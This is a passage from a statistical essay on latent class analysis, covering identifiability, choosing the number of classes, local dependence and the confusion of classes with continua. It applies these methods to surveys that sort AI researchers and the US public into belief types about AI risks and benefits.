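Only one way of dividing the questions needs to satisfy this condition. Take eight questions with three options each, and five classes. Groups of three, three and two questions have 27, 27 and 9 combinations. Each number exceeds 5, so each group counts as 5, and the left side is 15 while the right side is 12. Five such questions would also be enough, since groups of two, two and one give 5 + 5 + 3 = 13. With four questions the best total is 11, so the theorem doesn't guarantee recovery, even though the simple count gives 80 numbers for 44 unknowns. The condition also gives the correct result for the small cases above. Two classes and three yes-no questions just meet it, with 6 on both sides, and Goodman's model falls short, with 7 on the left and 8 on the right.

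The guarantee has exceptions, but Allman and colleagues prove that they make up a vanishingly small part of all possible shares and profiles. For instance, if two classes have identical profiles, moving share from one to the other doesn't change any answer probability. With three yes-no questions, two classes become unrecoverable if they are equally likely to answer yes to even one question, because only two questions then separate them. Real classes will rarely match exactly, but near matches are common and make the estimates very imprecise in any sample of realistic size.

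The theorem also assumes that the same people answer all the questions. If each respondent saw only two of three yes-no questions, the survey would give three "yes" rates and three pairwise associations, which are six numbers for estimating seven unknowns. Adding questions would not help if each person still answered only two, because a small class with an extreme profile can produce the same pairwise results as a larger class with a milder one. This matters for surveys that show random subsets of their questions, as the large 2023 survey of AI researchers did. An analyst should check how many people answered each set of three questions before fitting a model.

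### Choosing the number of classes

Allman and colleagues assume that the analyst knows the number of classes. Nobody knows that number for AI researchers, and fit alone can't determine it, because a model that puts each answer pattern in its own class fits any survey perfectly without explaining the answers. Every method of choosing the number therefore weighs fit against complexity in some way.

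The most common method is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC),

$$\text{BIC} = -2 \ln L + p \ln N$$

where $L$ is the highest likelihood the model reaches, $p$ is its number of free parameters and $N$ is the number of respondents. The analyst fits one class, then two, then three, and keeps the model with the lowest BIC. Despite the name, it needs no prior. It roughly approximates a fully Bayesian comparison, which asks how probable the data are under each number of classes after averaging over the prior.

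BIC's penalty for an extra class is large when questions have many options. With nine five-option statements, each extra class adds 37 parameters to the unordered model. With 111 respondents, the size of Field's survey, those parameters add 174 points to the BIC penalty, so the log-likelihood has to rise by about 87 to offset them. In the ordinal model, an extra class adds only ten parameters, and the log-likelihood has to rise by about 24. BIC can therefore select different numbers of classes for the two models on the same data, and the unordered model may miss a real class because each class needs so many parameters.

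A Bayesian can instead fit too many classes on purpose and let the prior empty the surplus ones. *Overfitting Bayesian Mixtures of Factor Analyzers with an Unknown Number of Components* (2017) sets out the procedure: choose a number that is certainly too large, run the sampler, and count the classes that still have members. The justification is a theorem that Rousseau and Mengersen published in 2011. As *Model Selection for Mixture Models* (2018) reports it, the combined share of the surplus classes shrinks to zero as the sample grows if

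$$a < \frac{d}{2}$$

where $a$ is the starting number for each class share in the Dirichlet prior and $d$ is the number of free answer probabilities per class. Eight three-option questions have $d = 16$, so any starting number below 8 qualifies, including the usual 1. Above the threshold, according to *Overfitting Bayesian Mixture Models with an Unknown Number of Components* (2015), the surplus classes tend to merge with one another or with real classes while keeping substantial shares. The analyst then sees several near-copies of the same belief type.

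The theorem applies to infinitely large samples. In a survey of a few hundred people, a surplus class often still has a few members, and the analyst has to decide how small a class to ignore. The exceptions mentioned above also mean that latent class models don't meet the strict form of identifiability the proof assumes. The theorem is therefore a good reason to expect the method to work, but not a guarantee.

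The third option is to treat the number of classes as unknown and give it a prior. Miller and Harrison (2015), in *Mixture models with a prior on the number of components*, showed that samplers built for Dirichlet process mixtures can also fit this kind of model. A Dirichlet process mixture assumes infinitely many classes, of which any sample contains only some. On data simulated from three groups, it kept adding tiny extra clusters, while the model with a prior on the number of classes converged on three as the sample grew.

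For categorical answers, Malsiner-Walli, Grün and Frühwirth-Schnatter (2024), in *Without Pain*, recommend a prior that favours few classes. It gives one class a probability of 57%, two classes 21% and three classes 10%, with an average of two classes. The data have to outweigh this prior before the model divides respondents into types, which seems appropriate for testing a claim that a profession is split into camps.

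An advantage of the Bayesian approach is that it gives a probability for each possible number of classes, whereas BIC selects a single number. Miller and Harrison applied their model to the speeds of 82 galaxies, a standard test case. It assigned probabilities of 14% to four groups, 19% to five, 19% to six and 15% to seven.

### Sample size and class separation

Simulations test these methods on data generated from known classes. *Deciding on the Number of Classes in Latent Class Analysis* (Nylund, Asparouhov and Muthén, 2007), a much-used comparison, covered latent class models and two related types of model at sample sizes of 200, 500 and 1,000. BIC did best among the information criteria. A slower method, the bootstrap likelihood ratio test, was very consistent across all the models. It measures how much an extra class improves the fit, then simulates many surveys from the model without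 the extra class and refits both models to each. If the real improvement is larger than nearly all the simulated ones, the extra class is kept.

The number of respondents needed depends mostly on how far apart the classes are. In the earlier worked example with three yes-no questions, the classes have shares of 0.3 and 0.7, and their "yes" rates differ by 70, 50 and 60 percentage points. Each respondent adds an average of about 0.145 to the log-likelihood advantage of two classes over one, and the second class adds four parameters. BIC begins to favour two classes when 2 × 0.145 × $N$ exceeds 4 ln $N$, at about 56 respondents. If the gaps are halved and the overall "yes" rates stay the same, the advantage per respondent falls to 0.0098 and the break-even point rises to roughly 1,500. These calculations ignore the small improvement that an extra class gains by fitting chance patterns. A survey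 of a hundred AI experts could therefore reveal two starkly opposed camps, but BIC would probably favour a single class if the camps differed only moderately.

More questions lower these thresholds. Malsiner-Walli and colleagues simulated 500 people in three equal classes answering 30 yes-no questions. In each class, the chance of a "yes" to any given question was either 80% or 20%. When local independence held, seven existing methods found between 3.0 and 3.2 classes on average over 30 data sets and assigned nearly everyone to the right class. Few surveys of AI researchers ask each person 30 questions.

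Lubke and Neale (2006), in *Distinguishing Between Latent Classes and Continuous Factors*, varied the separation between classes, measured as the gap between them relative to the spread within them. They generated 100 data sets for each design, with ten continuous measurements and about 200 people per class. At the smaller of their two separations, the classes differed by a little under half a standard deviation on a typical measurement. When they compared only models with different numbers of classes at this separation, BIC correctly chose two classes. When they added models without classes, in which people differ by degree along a continuous scale, BIC never ranked the true model first, though it did so 97% of the time at twice the separation.

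In their three-class data, however, BIC did worse at the larger separation, where a four-class model became competitive. BIC was right about the number of classes 71% of the time there, compared with 87% at the smaller separation. Published success rates like these are rough guides, so an analyst planning a survey would do better to simulate the actual questionnaire with plausible belief types.

### A continuum that looks like classes

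The failure at the smaller separation has a mathematical cause. Suppose a population has two classes with shares $\pi$ and $1 - \pi$, and write $\delta_i$ for the gap between their "yes" rates on question $i$. Under local independence, the covariance between the answers to questions $i$ and $j$ is

$$\text{Cov}(y_i, y_j) = \pi(1-\pi)\,\delta_i\,\delta_j$$

Suppose instead that there are no classes and everyone has a position on one continuous scale, such as general worry about AI. If question $i$ follows that scale with strength $\lambda_i$, the covariance between questions $i$ and $j$ is $\lambda_i \lambda_j$. Setting $\lambda_i = \sqrt{\pi(1-\pi)}\,\delta_i$ makes this formula identical to the one for classes. In the worked example, the first two questions have a covariance of 0.21 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.0735, and a scale with strengths of 0.321 and 0.229 gives the same covariance.

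More generally, $K$ classes imply the same covariances as $K - 1$ continuous scales. Lubke and Neale credit this result to a 1987 book by David Bartholomew and cite a 1994 illustration by Molenaar and von Eye. A researcher who studies only correlations will probably see five continuous dimensions in a population of six distinct types, and the reverse error is also possible. Only finer features of the data, such as lopsided distributions and combinations of three or more answers, can distinguish classes from dimensions.

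A researcher who fits only latent class models will therefore find classes on a continuum. Lubke and Neale generated data for 200 people who differed only by degree on one scale. They then fitted class models (in the form of latent profile analysis, because the measurements were continuous) and models with continuous scales. The averages for three of the models were:

| Model | Free parameters | Log-likelihood | BIC |
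|---|---|---|---|
| Two classes | 41 | −2,691 | 5,600 |
| Three classes | 62 | −2,527 | 5,383 |
| One continuous scale | 30 | −2,446 | 5,050 |

Among the class models, three classes beat two by more than 200 points. Nothing in the output looked wrong, since the classes were of reasonable size and all the estimates were possible values. But the true model fitted better with half as many parameters as the three-class model, and it had the best BIC 93% of the time when it was among the candidates. Data from two continuous scales also produced three classes when only class models were compared, and the true model had the best BIC every time it was included.

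The obvious remedy is to fit the rival model. For agree-disagree statements this takes one change to the ordinal formula given earlier, which is to replace the class centre $\mu_{kj}$ with the person's own position $\eta_i$ multiplied by the question's strength $\lambda_j$:

$$P(y_{ij} \le r \mid \eta_i) = F(\tau_{jr} - \lambda_j \eta_i)$$

Psychologists call this a latent trait model. With nine five-option statements, it has 45 parameters (36 thresholds and nine strengths), while a model with four ordinal classes has 66. With 111 respondents, the four-class model's log-likelihood would have to be about 49 higher for it to have the better BIC.

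An intermediate model keeps the four classes but places them at four points on a single scale, which takes 50 parameters. If it fits about as well as four unrestricted classes, the classes differ only in the degree of one attitude. The model would fit badly if one class was very worried about AI but wanted it developed faster, while most other worried people wanted to slow down. Representing that class would take at least two scales, so a fair test should include a two-scale model.

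*A conceptual and psychometric framework for distinguishing categories and dimensions* (De Boeck, Wilson and Acton, 2005) describes groups as like categories if their members are alike and the groups differ in kind, and as like segments of a dimension if members vary within each group and the groups differ only in amount. Its examples include attitude groups. The framework also allows mixed cases, which are plausible here, since AI researchers might form two camps that differ in kind, with strong and weak adherents in each.

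Factor mixture models describe this mixed case by giving each class its own continuous scale. They also correct the tendency of pure class models to find too many classes. Lubke and Neale simulated two slightly separated classes with variation by degree inside each. Among the pure class models, BIC favoured four classes, because the extra two accounted for variation within the real ones. But in the comparison that included more flexible models, BIC on average favoured a single continuous population over the true model, and so missed the second class.

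These comparisons are less decisive than one would think from the 93%. Lubke and Neale built their data to satisfy every assumption of the candidate models, and their measurements were continuous, which preserves more information than five answer options. Real attitudes needn't follow a bell curve within a class, and Lubke and Neale warn that departures from that shape produce extra classes. Risk estimates, for example, have a long upper tail, so latent profile analysis of the raw percentages would probably split even a single belief type into a large group with low estimates and a small group with high ones. Grouping the percentages into bands avoids this particular error, because a latent class model lets each band have any probability.

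Some researchers doubt that there is always a correct number of classes. *Exploring Sensory Subgroups in Typical Development and Autism Spectrum Development* relays an argument that asking how many classes exist may be ill-posed unless the groups are well separated and don't overlap. This may not matter much for policy. A committee could use "low, middle and high concern" as convenient labels for parts of a scale, provided no one mistakes the boundaries for real divisions or reports that a researcher has "switched camps" after a small change of mind.

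### When answers are related within a class

The second objection concerns local independence. If two answers are related within a class, a standard latent class model can reproduce the relation only by adding classes. Malsiner-Walli and colleagues measured the effect by repeating their simulation with correlations of 0.3 between some of the questions within each class. This dependence is modest. If two related questions each have a "yes" rate of 80%, people who say yes to one say yes to the other 86% of the time, compared with 56% for people who say no to the first.

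The true number of classes was always three. The table shows the average number that five of the existing methods found and how well their groups matched the true ones, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

| Method | Classes, independent answers | Classes, related answers | Match, independent | Match, related |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BayesLCA with BIC | 3.0 | 4.1 | 0.96 | 0.68 |
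| poLCA with BIC | 3.0 | 4.2 | 0.95 | 0.67 |
| Rmixmod with a similar criterion | 3.2 | 7.1 | 0.95 | 0.68 |
| PReMiuM, a Dirichlet process mixture | 3.1 | 8.7 | 0.96 | 0.52 |
| LCAvarsel, which drops redundant questions | 3.0 | 3.4 | 0.96 | 0.67 |

The same thing happened with data on 425 real patients with low back pain, whom physiotherapists had sorted into three types. Using 36 yes-no symptoms per patient, poLCA found five classes and PReMiuM found eight. When Malsiner-Walli and colleagues fitted standard models to each type separately, two types needed two classes each and the third needed one, which adds up to poLCA's five. The extra classes were probably subdivisions of the physiotherapists' types.

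A survey of AI researchers is at least as exposed to this problem. Answers to several questions about loss of control will be related even among people of the same belief type, and so will answers to questions that share an answer format. In the study of US adults by Rafe and colleagues, answers to most pairs of questions were still related within the four classes.

Larger samples make the error worse. The improvement in fit from an extra class grows in proportion to the number of respondents, while BIC's penalty grows only with the logarithm of that number. Suppose everyone belongs to one type, but the answers to three yes-no questions are related as they were in the example with halved gaps, because the questions are worded alike. The arithmetic is the same as in that example, so BIC would usually select one class in a survey of 300 people but would select two in a survey of 3,000. Someone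 comparing the surveys might wrongly conclude that the field had polarised.

*Finite mixture models do not reliably learn the number of components* (Cai, Campbell and Broderick, 2020) proves that if the assumed shape of the groups is even slightly wrong, the posterior probability of any particular number of groups goes to zero as the amount of data grows, and the posterior shifts to ever larger numbers. Setting a maximum doesn't help, because the posterior then typically concentrates at that maximum.

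The simulations used up to 10,000 observations and a model that assumed each group followed a bell curve. The model settled on one group when the data came from a single bell curve, but it kept adding groups as observations increased when the data came from a single Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and longer tails. The model was also applied to measurements of gene activity from about 3,000 mouse brain cells. It found the accepted number of cell groups when given 100 of the cells, and more than that number when given more cells.

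The theorem does not strictly apply to latent class models. It requires strict identifiability, which these models lack. It also requires that no finite number of groups could reproduce the data exactly, whereas one class per answer pattern always can. The number of classes therefore has a ceiling for a survey with a fixed list of questions, but that ceiling is too high to help much: it could be in the thousands for eight three-option questions. The simulation by Malsiner-Walli and colleagues is more relevant evidence, although it used only one sample size and one pattern of dependence.

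An analyst can remove the dependence by dropping questions that repeat one another. LCAvarsel automates this. Among the existing methods, it came closest to three classes, but its groups matched the true ones no better than those from BayesLCA, poLCA or Rmixmod. Alternatively, the analyst can keep all the questions and allow chosen pairs to be related within classes, but then has to find the right pairs. *Detecting Conditional Dependence Using Flexible Bayesian Latent Class Analysis* addresses this problem.

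Malsiner-Walli and colleagues propose a two-layer model in which each cluster, their term for a real group, is itself a small latent class model with up to five classes. These inner classes have no meaning of their own and only reproduce the relations between answers within the cluster. Any inner class could in principle belong to any cluster, so the prior has to keep each cluster's inner classes together by pulling their profiles towards a common centre.

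With at least three inner classes and a strong enough pull, the model found between 2.9 and 3.3 clusters in the simulated data with related answers, and the match with the true groups rose to between 0.71 and 0.78. It also found three clusters in the back-pain data and three when the answers were independent, so the extra flexibility did no harm there. With a weak pull, however, it found between four and seven clusters in the related data. The prior in effect sets how much members of one type may differ, and belief types have no expert panel, like the physiotherapists for the back-pain data, to judge whether the setting is right. An analyst should therefore report the number of clusters under several settings.

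Other methods assume that the model is slightly wrong and limit the effect of that error in large samples. Cai and colleagues list several, including the coarsened likelihood of Miller and Dunson from 2019. Its usual approximation raises the likelihood to the power $\alpha/(\alpha + N)$, so $N$ respondents count as only $\alpha N/(\alpha + N)$. With $\alpha = 500$, a survey of 2,778 people counts as about 424, and no survey can count as more than 500. Slight dependence between answers then no longer produces new classes as the sample grows.

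The drawback of coarsening is that it makes small but real classes harder to find. A belief type held by 2% of those 2,778 people has 56 members, but after coarsening they count as about eight. The analyst chooses $\alpha$ according to how accurate the model seems. A sensible precaution is to raise $\alpha$ gradually and see which classes appear early and which appear only at high values, where the model's assumptions are taken as nearly exact.

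## Studies that have sorted AI researchers into types

Bao's (2022) doctoral dissertation, *Scientists’ Perspectives on the Social Impacts and Regulations of Artificial Intelligence*, includes a latent class model of AI researchers, although the model does not cover timelines. Bao surveyed US-based scientists who had published AI papers between 2010 and 2020. They responded in March and April 2022, months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the levels of opinion are out of date. The analysis is still worth examining in detail because it shows most of the problems described so far in real data.

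### Five classes of AI scientists

Bao received 2,352 usable replies and analysed 2,199, excluding people in the arts and humanities and those who said their work had nothing to do with AI. About 63% of all respondents were university faculty, and 16.5% were scientists or engineers in industry. Respondents rated how likely AI was to have each of ten consequences, on a seven-point scale from "not at all likely" to "certain". Bao dropped two consequences, less bias in human decisions and a change in what it means to be human, because they didn't clearly belong with either the benefits or the risks. The four remaining benefits were a stronger US economy, more national security, better health and help against terrorism. The four remaining risks were worse inequality, too much power for some people, threats to personal liberties and the loss of jobs to automation.

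Bao then reduced the seven-point scale to three categories: low ("not at all likely", "very unlikely" and "unlikely"), middle ("somewhat likely") and high ("likely", "very likely" and "certain"). With three categories, a five-class model of the eight questions has 5 × 8 × 2 + 4 = 84 free parameters, or about 26 respondents per parameter. With all seven points, it would have had 244 parameters.

Grouping the ratings into categories loses information. The average rating was 5.0 for the benefits and 4.8 for the risks, and 5 on this scale means "likely", the lowest point of the high category. The boundary is therefore where many of the answers lie. The model treats someone who rates every consequence "likely" the same as someone who rates every one "certain", but a single step down to "somewhat likely" changes the category.

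Bao fitted the models by maximum likelihood with the poLCA package and chose the five-class model because it had the lowest BIC and was easy to interpret. The ambivalent class (41%) expects large benefits and large risks. The supportive class (23%) expects large benefits with low or moderate risks, and the sceptical class (21%) expects the reverse. The ambiguous class (9%) gives many middling answers, and the indifferent class (6%) expects little benefit or risk.

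The classes differ in their politics and their views on regulation. The three middle columns of the table below show averages on five-point scales. Social views are scored from 1 (liberal) to 5 (conservative), and responses to the two statements are scored from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Class | Social views | Existing rules for AI applications are sufficient | Advancing AI quickly matters more than protection from unknown risks | Citizens should have a say in new rules |
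|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambivalent | 2.18 | 2.19 | 2.29 | 78% |
| Supportive | 2.43 | 2.60 | 2.70 | 71% |
| Sceptical | 1.78 | 1.87 | 1.83 | 82% |
| Ambiguous | 2.26 | 2.38 | 2.35 | 79% |
| Indifferent | 2.37 | 2.47 | 2.38 | 61% |

On average, all five classes lean liberal in their social views and disagree that the existing rules are sufficient, so the supportive class does not oppose regulation as a group. Its members tend to agree that regulating AI may slow down important science (3.35), but so do the ambivalent scientists (3.32).

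The sceptics stand out most, and are the most liberal class on both social and economic issues. In Bao's regression comparing them with the ambivalent class, each step towards conservatism lowered the odds of being a sceptic by 28% on social issues and 25% on economic issues. Sceptics were also less inclined to see science as the best source of knowledge. The table compares assigned classes, and misclassification tends to shrink the measured differences, which is the bias Bolck and colleagues set out to correct, so the true gaps are probably somewhat wider.

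The sceptics thought it moderately likely that AI would help the economy and people's health, but much less likely that it would improve national security or help against terrorism. A liberal scientist may well doubt that AI makes the country safer without doubting that it is useful, and some of the sceptics might have been placed in the ambivalent class if the survey had included questions about medicine and education. The questions about security and terrorism are also nearly the same, so the model probably counts one opinion twice.

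Age, gender, values, attention to the news, research field and collaboration together accounted for only about 10% of the variation in perceived risks and 12% of the variation in perceived benefits (each figure includes a tiny contribution from the other rating). The regression did not include employer, so it can't show whether industry scientists are more often supportive, although the sample contains enough of them (nearly 400) to find out.

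The class shares are close to what they would be if scientists' views of risk and benefit were unrelated. The ambivalent and sceptical classes, 62% of the sample, see high risks, and the ambivalent and supportive classes, 64%, see high benefits. Unrelated views would put 0.62 × 0.64 = 40% of the scientists in the ambivalent class, which has 41%. The same arithmetic predicts 24% for the supportive class and 22% for the sceptical class, each within about a percentage point of the actual share. In Bao's regressions, the risk a scientist sees explains less than 1% of the variation in the benefits that the scientist expects.

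So the three large classes look much like what you would get by drawing one line across a scale of perceived benefits and another across a separate scale of perceived risks. They could still be real types, but BIC was only used to compare models with classes, and the obvious rival has none. That rival would place each scientist on two continuous scales, one behind the four benefit questions and one behind the four risk questions. It needs 16 thresholds, eight strengths and one correlation between the scales, 25 parameters in all. With 2,199 respondents, the five-class model's log-likelihood would have to be about 227 higher to win on BIC. Anyone with the data could run this test in an afternoon. (It would not settle whether some of the ambivalent scientists simply tick "likely" for everything.)

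Bao also fitted a second latent class model to the same survey, using respondents' views on which of 13 groups, from university scientists to courts and end users, should have a say in AI regulation. Each respondent therefore has one class for views on consequences and another for views on regulation. The classes depend on the questions used, and neither set of questions covers when human-level AI will arrive or whether people could lose control of it.

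### The same survey with different shares

In 2025 Bao, Mikhaila Calice and Dominique Brossard published a journal article that again compares AI scientists with the public. O'Donovan and colleagues summarise it as a latent profile analysis of a survey of 2,352 AI scientists, the same number as in the dissertation. Its class shares are quite different from the dissertation's.

For the public's views, the dissertation had relied on *Whose AI?* (2022), an earlier latent class analysis by Bao and colleagues. It covered 2,700 US adults surveyed in February and March 2020. The table compares the four results, using a single name where the publications label the same class slightly differently.

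| Class | Scientists, dissertation | Scientists, 2025 article | Public, 2020 survey | Public, 2025 article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambivalent | 41% | 40.9% | 28.5% | 21.2% |
| Supportive | 23% | 20.6% | none | 4.4% |
| Sceptical | 21% | 9.5% | 33.3% | 25.3% |
| Ambiguous | 9% | 28.8% | 7.5% | 45.9% |
| Indifferent | 6% | 0.2% | 6.6% | 3.1% |
| Tepid | none | none | 24.0% | none |

Among scientists, the ambivalent and supportive classes barely changed. The sceptical class lost more than half its share, the indifferent class almost disappeared, and the ambiguous class tripled. If the respondents were essentially the same people, about one in five must have moved to a different class without changing any answers.

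The only documented difference is that the dissertation treats the answers as three categories and the article treats them as numbers. That could move people between classes, but O'Donovan and colleagues don't report which questions they used in the new model, whether they included the 153 people left out of the dissertation's analysis, or how they chose the number of classes. The cause of the change is therefore not established. An indifferent class of 0.2% would have about five members, far too few to estimate an answer profile.

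In both analyses, AI scientists are more often ambivalent or supportive than the public and less often sceptical. But the estimated share of sceptics among AI scientists is a fifth in one analysis and a tenth in the other, and a news report could quote either figure as a finding about the profession.

Bao acknowledges weaknesses in the comparison with the public. The dissertation fitted separate models to the two samples, so the "sceptical" group has a different answer profile in each. For example, the sceptical scientists expected AI to do slightly more for the economy and health than the sceptical public did. The surveys were also two years apart. Bao suggests fitting one model to both samples, so that they have the same profiles and differ only in the share of people who fit each one. This would make the labels comparable, provided that scientists and the public mean the same thing by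 "likely".

Scientists and the public differ mostly in how they rate AI's benefits. On the seven-point scale, scientists gave AI an average of 5.2 for strengthening the US economy, while the public gave it 3.7. For giving some people too much power, the averages were 5.2 and 5.1. Much of the apparent difference in types is therefore a difference in how highly the two groups rate the benefits.

### Field's two viewpoints

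Field's survey deals more directly with the dispute over advanced AI. Field transcribed 42 of the researcher Vael Gates's interviews with AI experts, used Anthropic's model Claude to extract the main objections and counterarguments, and turned the nine most common objections into survey statements. Besides the off switch and overstated risks, the statements cover whether AGI is too far away to worry about, whether existing methods can produce it, whether future AIs will be tools without goals of their own, and whether advanced AIs will develop a drive for self-preservation. The other three concern the moral status of AIs, whether safety work wastes time, and whether technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

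The 111 respondents split on several points. About 42% agreed that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about, 51% expected self-preservation drives to emerge, and 35% thought people could always turn a misbehaving AI off. They agreed more on others. About 77% said that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and only 17% said that safety work often slows progress and wastes time.

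Field's two viewpoints, AI as a controllable tool and AI as an uncontrollable agent, come from a network diagram in which each belief is a point. A line joins two beliefs if their correlation is at least 0.25 and statistically significant. One cluster consists of the beliefs that AIs will have no goals of their own, that people can switch them off, and that the risks are overstated. The other consists of the beliefs that advanced AIs will try to preserve themselves and that researchers should worry about catastrophe.

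These are clusters of statements, and people don't necessarily form the same clusters. Suppose three statements about controllable AI each divide a group in half, and every pair has a correlation of 0.25. The network would join all three. Yet only 44% of people would give the same answer to all three, compared with 25% if the answers were unrelated. The other 56% would mix the two viewpoints.

Field's percentages show that many experts mix views from the agent and tool clusters. Since 77% agreed that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, at least 20% must have agreed with both statements, one of which belongs to each cluster. A researcher can reasonably think that a danger deserves attention and that the loudest warnings exaggerate it.

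A few unusual respondents can also produce much of a correlation. Safety researchers averaged 1.29 on the off-switch statement and 1.57 on the statement that risks are overstated, while everyone else averaged about 2.9 and 3.3. If safety researchers are 8% or 9% of the sample, this gap alone creates a correlation of about 0.13 to 0.15 between the two statements, even if the answers are unrelated within each group. That is over half of the correlation the network requires. Safety researchers' averages on all nine statements are multiples of one seventh, which suggests that only seven of them answered.

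Surveys of this kind can be designed to group scenarios rather than people. PsyPost's *experts and the public have radically different visions of an automated future* describes a study in which each participant rated a random selection from 71 scenarios about AI, ranging from algorithms that tutor students to machines that destroy humanity. This design works well for mapping which scenarios people see as likely or desirable, but poorly for sorting the participants, because any two of them may have rated few of the same scenarios.

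To find classes of people, an analyst would have to fit a latent class model to each expert's nine answers. Field's data cover only 111 people, and even with two classes the unordered model has 2 × 36 + 1 = 73 parameters. The ordinal version has 46. A model with a single continuous scale from "tool" to "agent" has 45, so BIC would penalise it and the ordinal two-class model almost equally, and would favour whichever fit better. With so few people, the result might well be close.

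The strongest hint that some beliefs really do go together comes from a different question, in which Field asked when humanity should build AGI, with options from never to as fast as possible. People who wanted it soon averaged 3.4 on the statement that we can always turn AIs off, and people who never wanted it averaged 1.8, which is a large gap on a five-point scale. However, the question measures when people want AGI, not when they expect it. The only statement about timelines, that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about, combines a forecast with a judgement about priorities, so an expert who expects AGI in 30 years could agree or disagree with it.

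Field also tested whether reading could change participants' views. He randomly assigned each participant one of four texts: an essay by the computer scientist Stuart Russell on the problem of aligning AI with human aims, Bill Joy's older warning about new technologies, a dramatic near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a WIRED article about AI that did not mention AGI or existential risk. Participants rated the nine statements before and after reading. Concern rose slightly, but no text had a clear effect.

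Field takes this as support for robust and distinct worldviews, but the support is weak. Only 87 people got past the reading to the final part of the survey, or about 22 per text. If only the final answers were compared, those of two groups given different texts would have to differ by about 0.7 points on a five-point scale to be statistically significant. Comparing each person's two answers makes the test more sensitive, but it could still miss a modest effect. A short text could also fail to change people's views whether they fall into two camps or along a continuum.

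Field also explains the divide by unfamiliarity with the safety literature. Among those who knew the term "scalable oversight" (ways of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% thought we can always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of the rest. Reading the literature may have changed their minds, but people who were already worried are also more likely to read it, and some of those who knew the term were safety researchers. Only the survey's reading experiment could distinguish between these explanations, and it didn't show that reading made much difference.

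### Classes of the US public

Studies of the public have larger samples, and they show how much the classes depend on the questions. Rafe and colleagues kept four classes in their analysis of the 2024 Pew survey. On six questions about specific dangers, such as impersonation, misuse of personal information and job losses, the typical answers were as follows:

| Class | Share | Typical answer on the six dangers |
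|---|---|---|
| AI Ambivalent | 10.6% | spread out, often "not at all" or "not too" concerned |
| Moderate Skeptics | 17.5% | "somewhat concerned" |
| Concerned Pragmatists | 42.8% | "very concerned" |
| Extreme Alarm | 29.1% | "extremely concerned" |

The table suggests that Americans mostly line up on a single continuum of concern, although Rafe and colleagues conclude that they don't. The classes follow the steps of the answer scale, and their order is the same on the other questions. The share who distrust AI with important decisions rises from 46% of the Moderate Skeptics to 68% of the Concerned Pragmatists and 79% of the Extreme Alarm class. The share who say regulation hasn't gone far enough rises from 44% to 65% and 67% across the same classes.

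The main exception they offer is a question outside the model about whether AI drives better than people. The Moderate Skeptics were the most doubtful that it does, although two other classes were more worried about AI in general. This is some evidence that the classes differ in kind, but they differed less clearly on this question than on nearly all the others about driving. Members of the Extreme Alarm class had a probability of up to 94% of choosing "extremely concerned" on a single question, which could reflect strong fear, a habit of choosing the ends of the scale, or both.

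The number of classes was a judgement call. BIC was still falling at seven classes, the most that Rafe and colleagues tried. It fell from 98,939 with four classes to 98,252 with five and 97,584 with seven. They stopped at four because the gains were getting smaller and the smallest of the five classes held only 1.5% of the sample, below the 5% minimum they had set. Most pairs of answers were still related within the four classes, so BIC would be expected to keep falling as classes were added, and choosing four anyway was defensible.

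The 5% rule against small classes would be riskier with AI researchers. In the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, 3.4% named existential risk as their main worry. If a belief type of about that size exists, applying the rule would merge it with neighbouring types, and an analyst might report finding no such type.

Rafe and colleagues ran two other checks that a study of AI researchers could copy. They left out each of the nine questions in turn and found four similar classes every time, although in one case a class's share moved by 8.5 percentage points, a large change when two of the classes hold less than 20%. They also fitted the model separately to Republicans and Democrats and compared the answer profiles. On an index where 1 means identical proportions, the overall similarity was 0.96, but the lowest value was 0.79, below their threshold of 0.85. The same comparison between university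 researchers and company staff would show whether one set of classes fits both groups.

The two public typologies can't be compared over time, even though both start from large samples of US adults. *Whose AI?* used questions about risks and benefits, so people who expected a lot of both could form their own class. The Pew questions are nearly all about concerns, so someone with great hopes and great fears would probably be placed in the Extreme Alarm class with people who expect nothing good from AI. In *Whose AI?*, "ambivalent" describes people who see high risks and high benefits, but in the Pew typology it describes the least worried class.

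Spread-out answers like those of the AI Ambivalent class may come from people who are unsure. *Are individuals who are positive about artificial intelligence also more unsure?* (2025) uses a different kind of mixture model, designed to separate uncertainty from opinion. Such a model treats the answers to a question as a mix of a binomial distribution, which clusters around a typical view, and a uniform distribution, in which every option is equally likely. The weight of the uniform part serves as a measure of how unsure people are. The basic form of the model covers one question at a time, so it can show that a topic divides people but not which beliefs go together.

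Public opinion has remained mixed since these surveys. *AI Topline* (University of Wisconsin–Madison, 2026) reports a survey of 2,519 US adults in October 2025. Respondents saw both risks and benefits, much as in the university's 2022 report. AI was not a polarised issue, though trust in scientists to keep the public's interests in mind differed by party. The share of people in each class could still have changed while the overall figures stayed steady.

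Demographics predict the public's classes as poorly as background predicts scientists' views. In the Pew data, men's odds of being in the least worried class rather than the Concerned Pragmatists were about twice women's. But ten characteristics together, including age, education, income and party, did little to predict class membership (a pseudo-R² of 0.025, where 0 means no improvement). If the same is true of researchers' beliefs about advanced AI, asking researchers what they think would be more reliable than inferring it from their age, field and politics.

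### AGI inevitability and existential risk

O'Donovan and colleagues found a link between beliefs that any typology of AI researchers should reproduce, though they didn't sort researchers into types themselves. They asked whether AGI is inevitable, without defining AGI. About 51% agreed, 24% disagreed and 25% chose neither. Those who thought AGI inevitable were more likely to name existential risk or alignment (keeping AI in line with human values) as their greatest worry (5% versus 1%).

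The low percentages matter as much as the fivefold difference in judging whether this worry marks a belief type. Out of 1,000 researchers, about 510 would think AGI inevitable, and about 25 of them would name existential risk or alignment, compared with two or three of the 240 who disagree. So although a researcher with this worry very probably thinks AGI is inevitable, 95% of those who think so worry more about something else.

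A latent class model could account for this in two ways. There might be a small class of people who expect AGI and fear it, and a much larger class who expect it but have other concerns. Or there might be one broad class of AGI believers, few of whom name existential risk. Only in the first case should the people who name existential risk also differ from other AGI believers on further questions, such as how fast AI should be developed.

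The other worries don't fit a simple split between futurists and sceptics. AGI believers were also more likely to name privacy (5% versus 2%), a fairly concrete concern. Ratings of each worry would suit a latent class model better than a single choice, since choosing one worry rules out most of the others.

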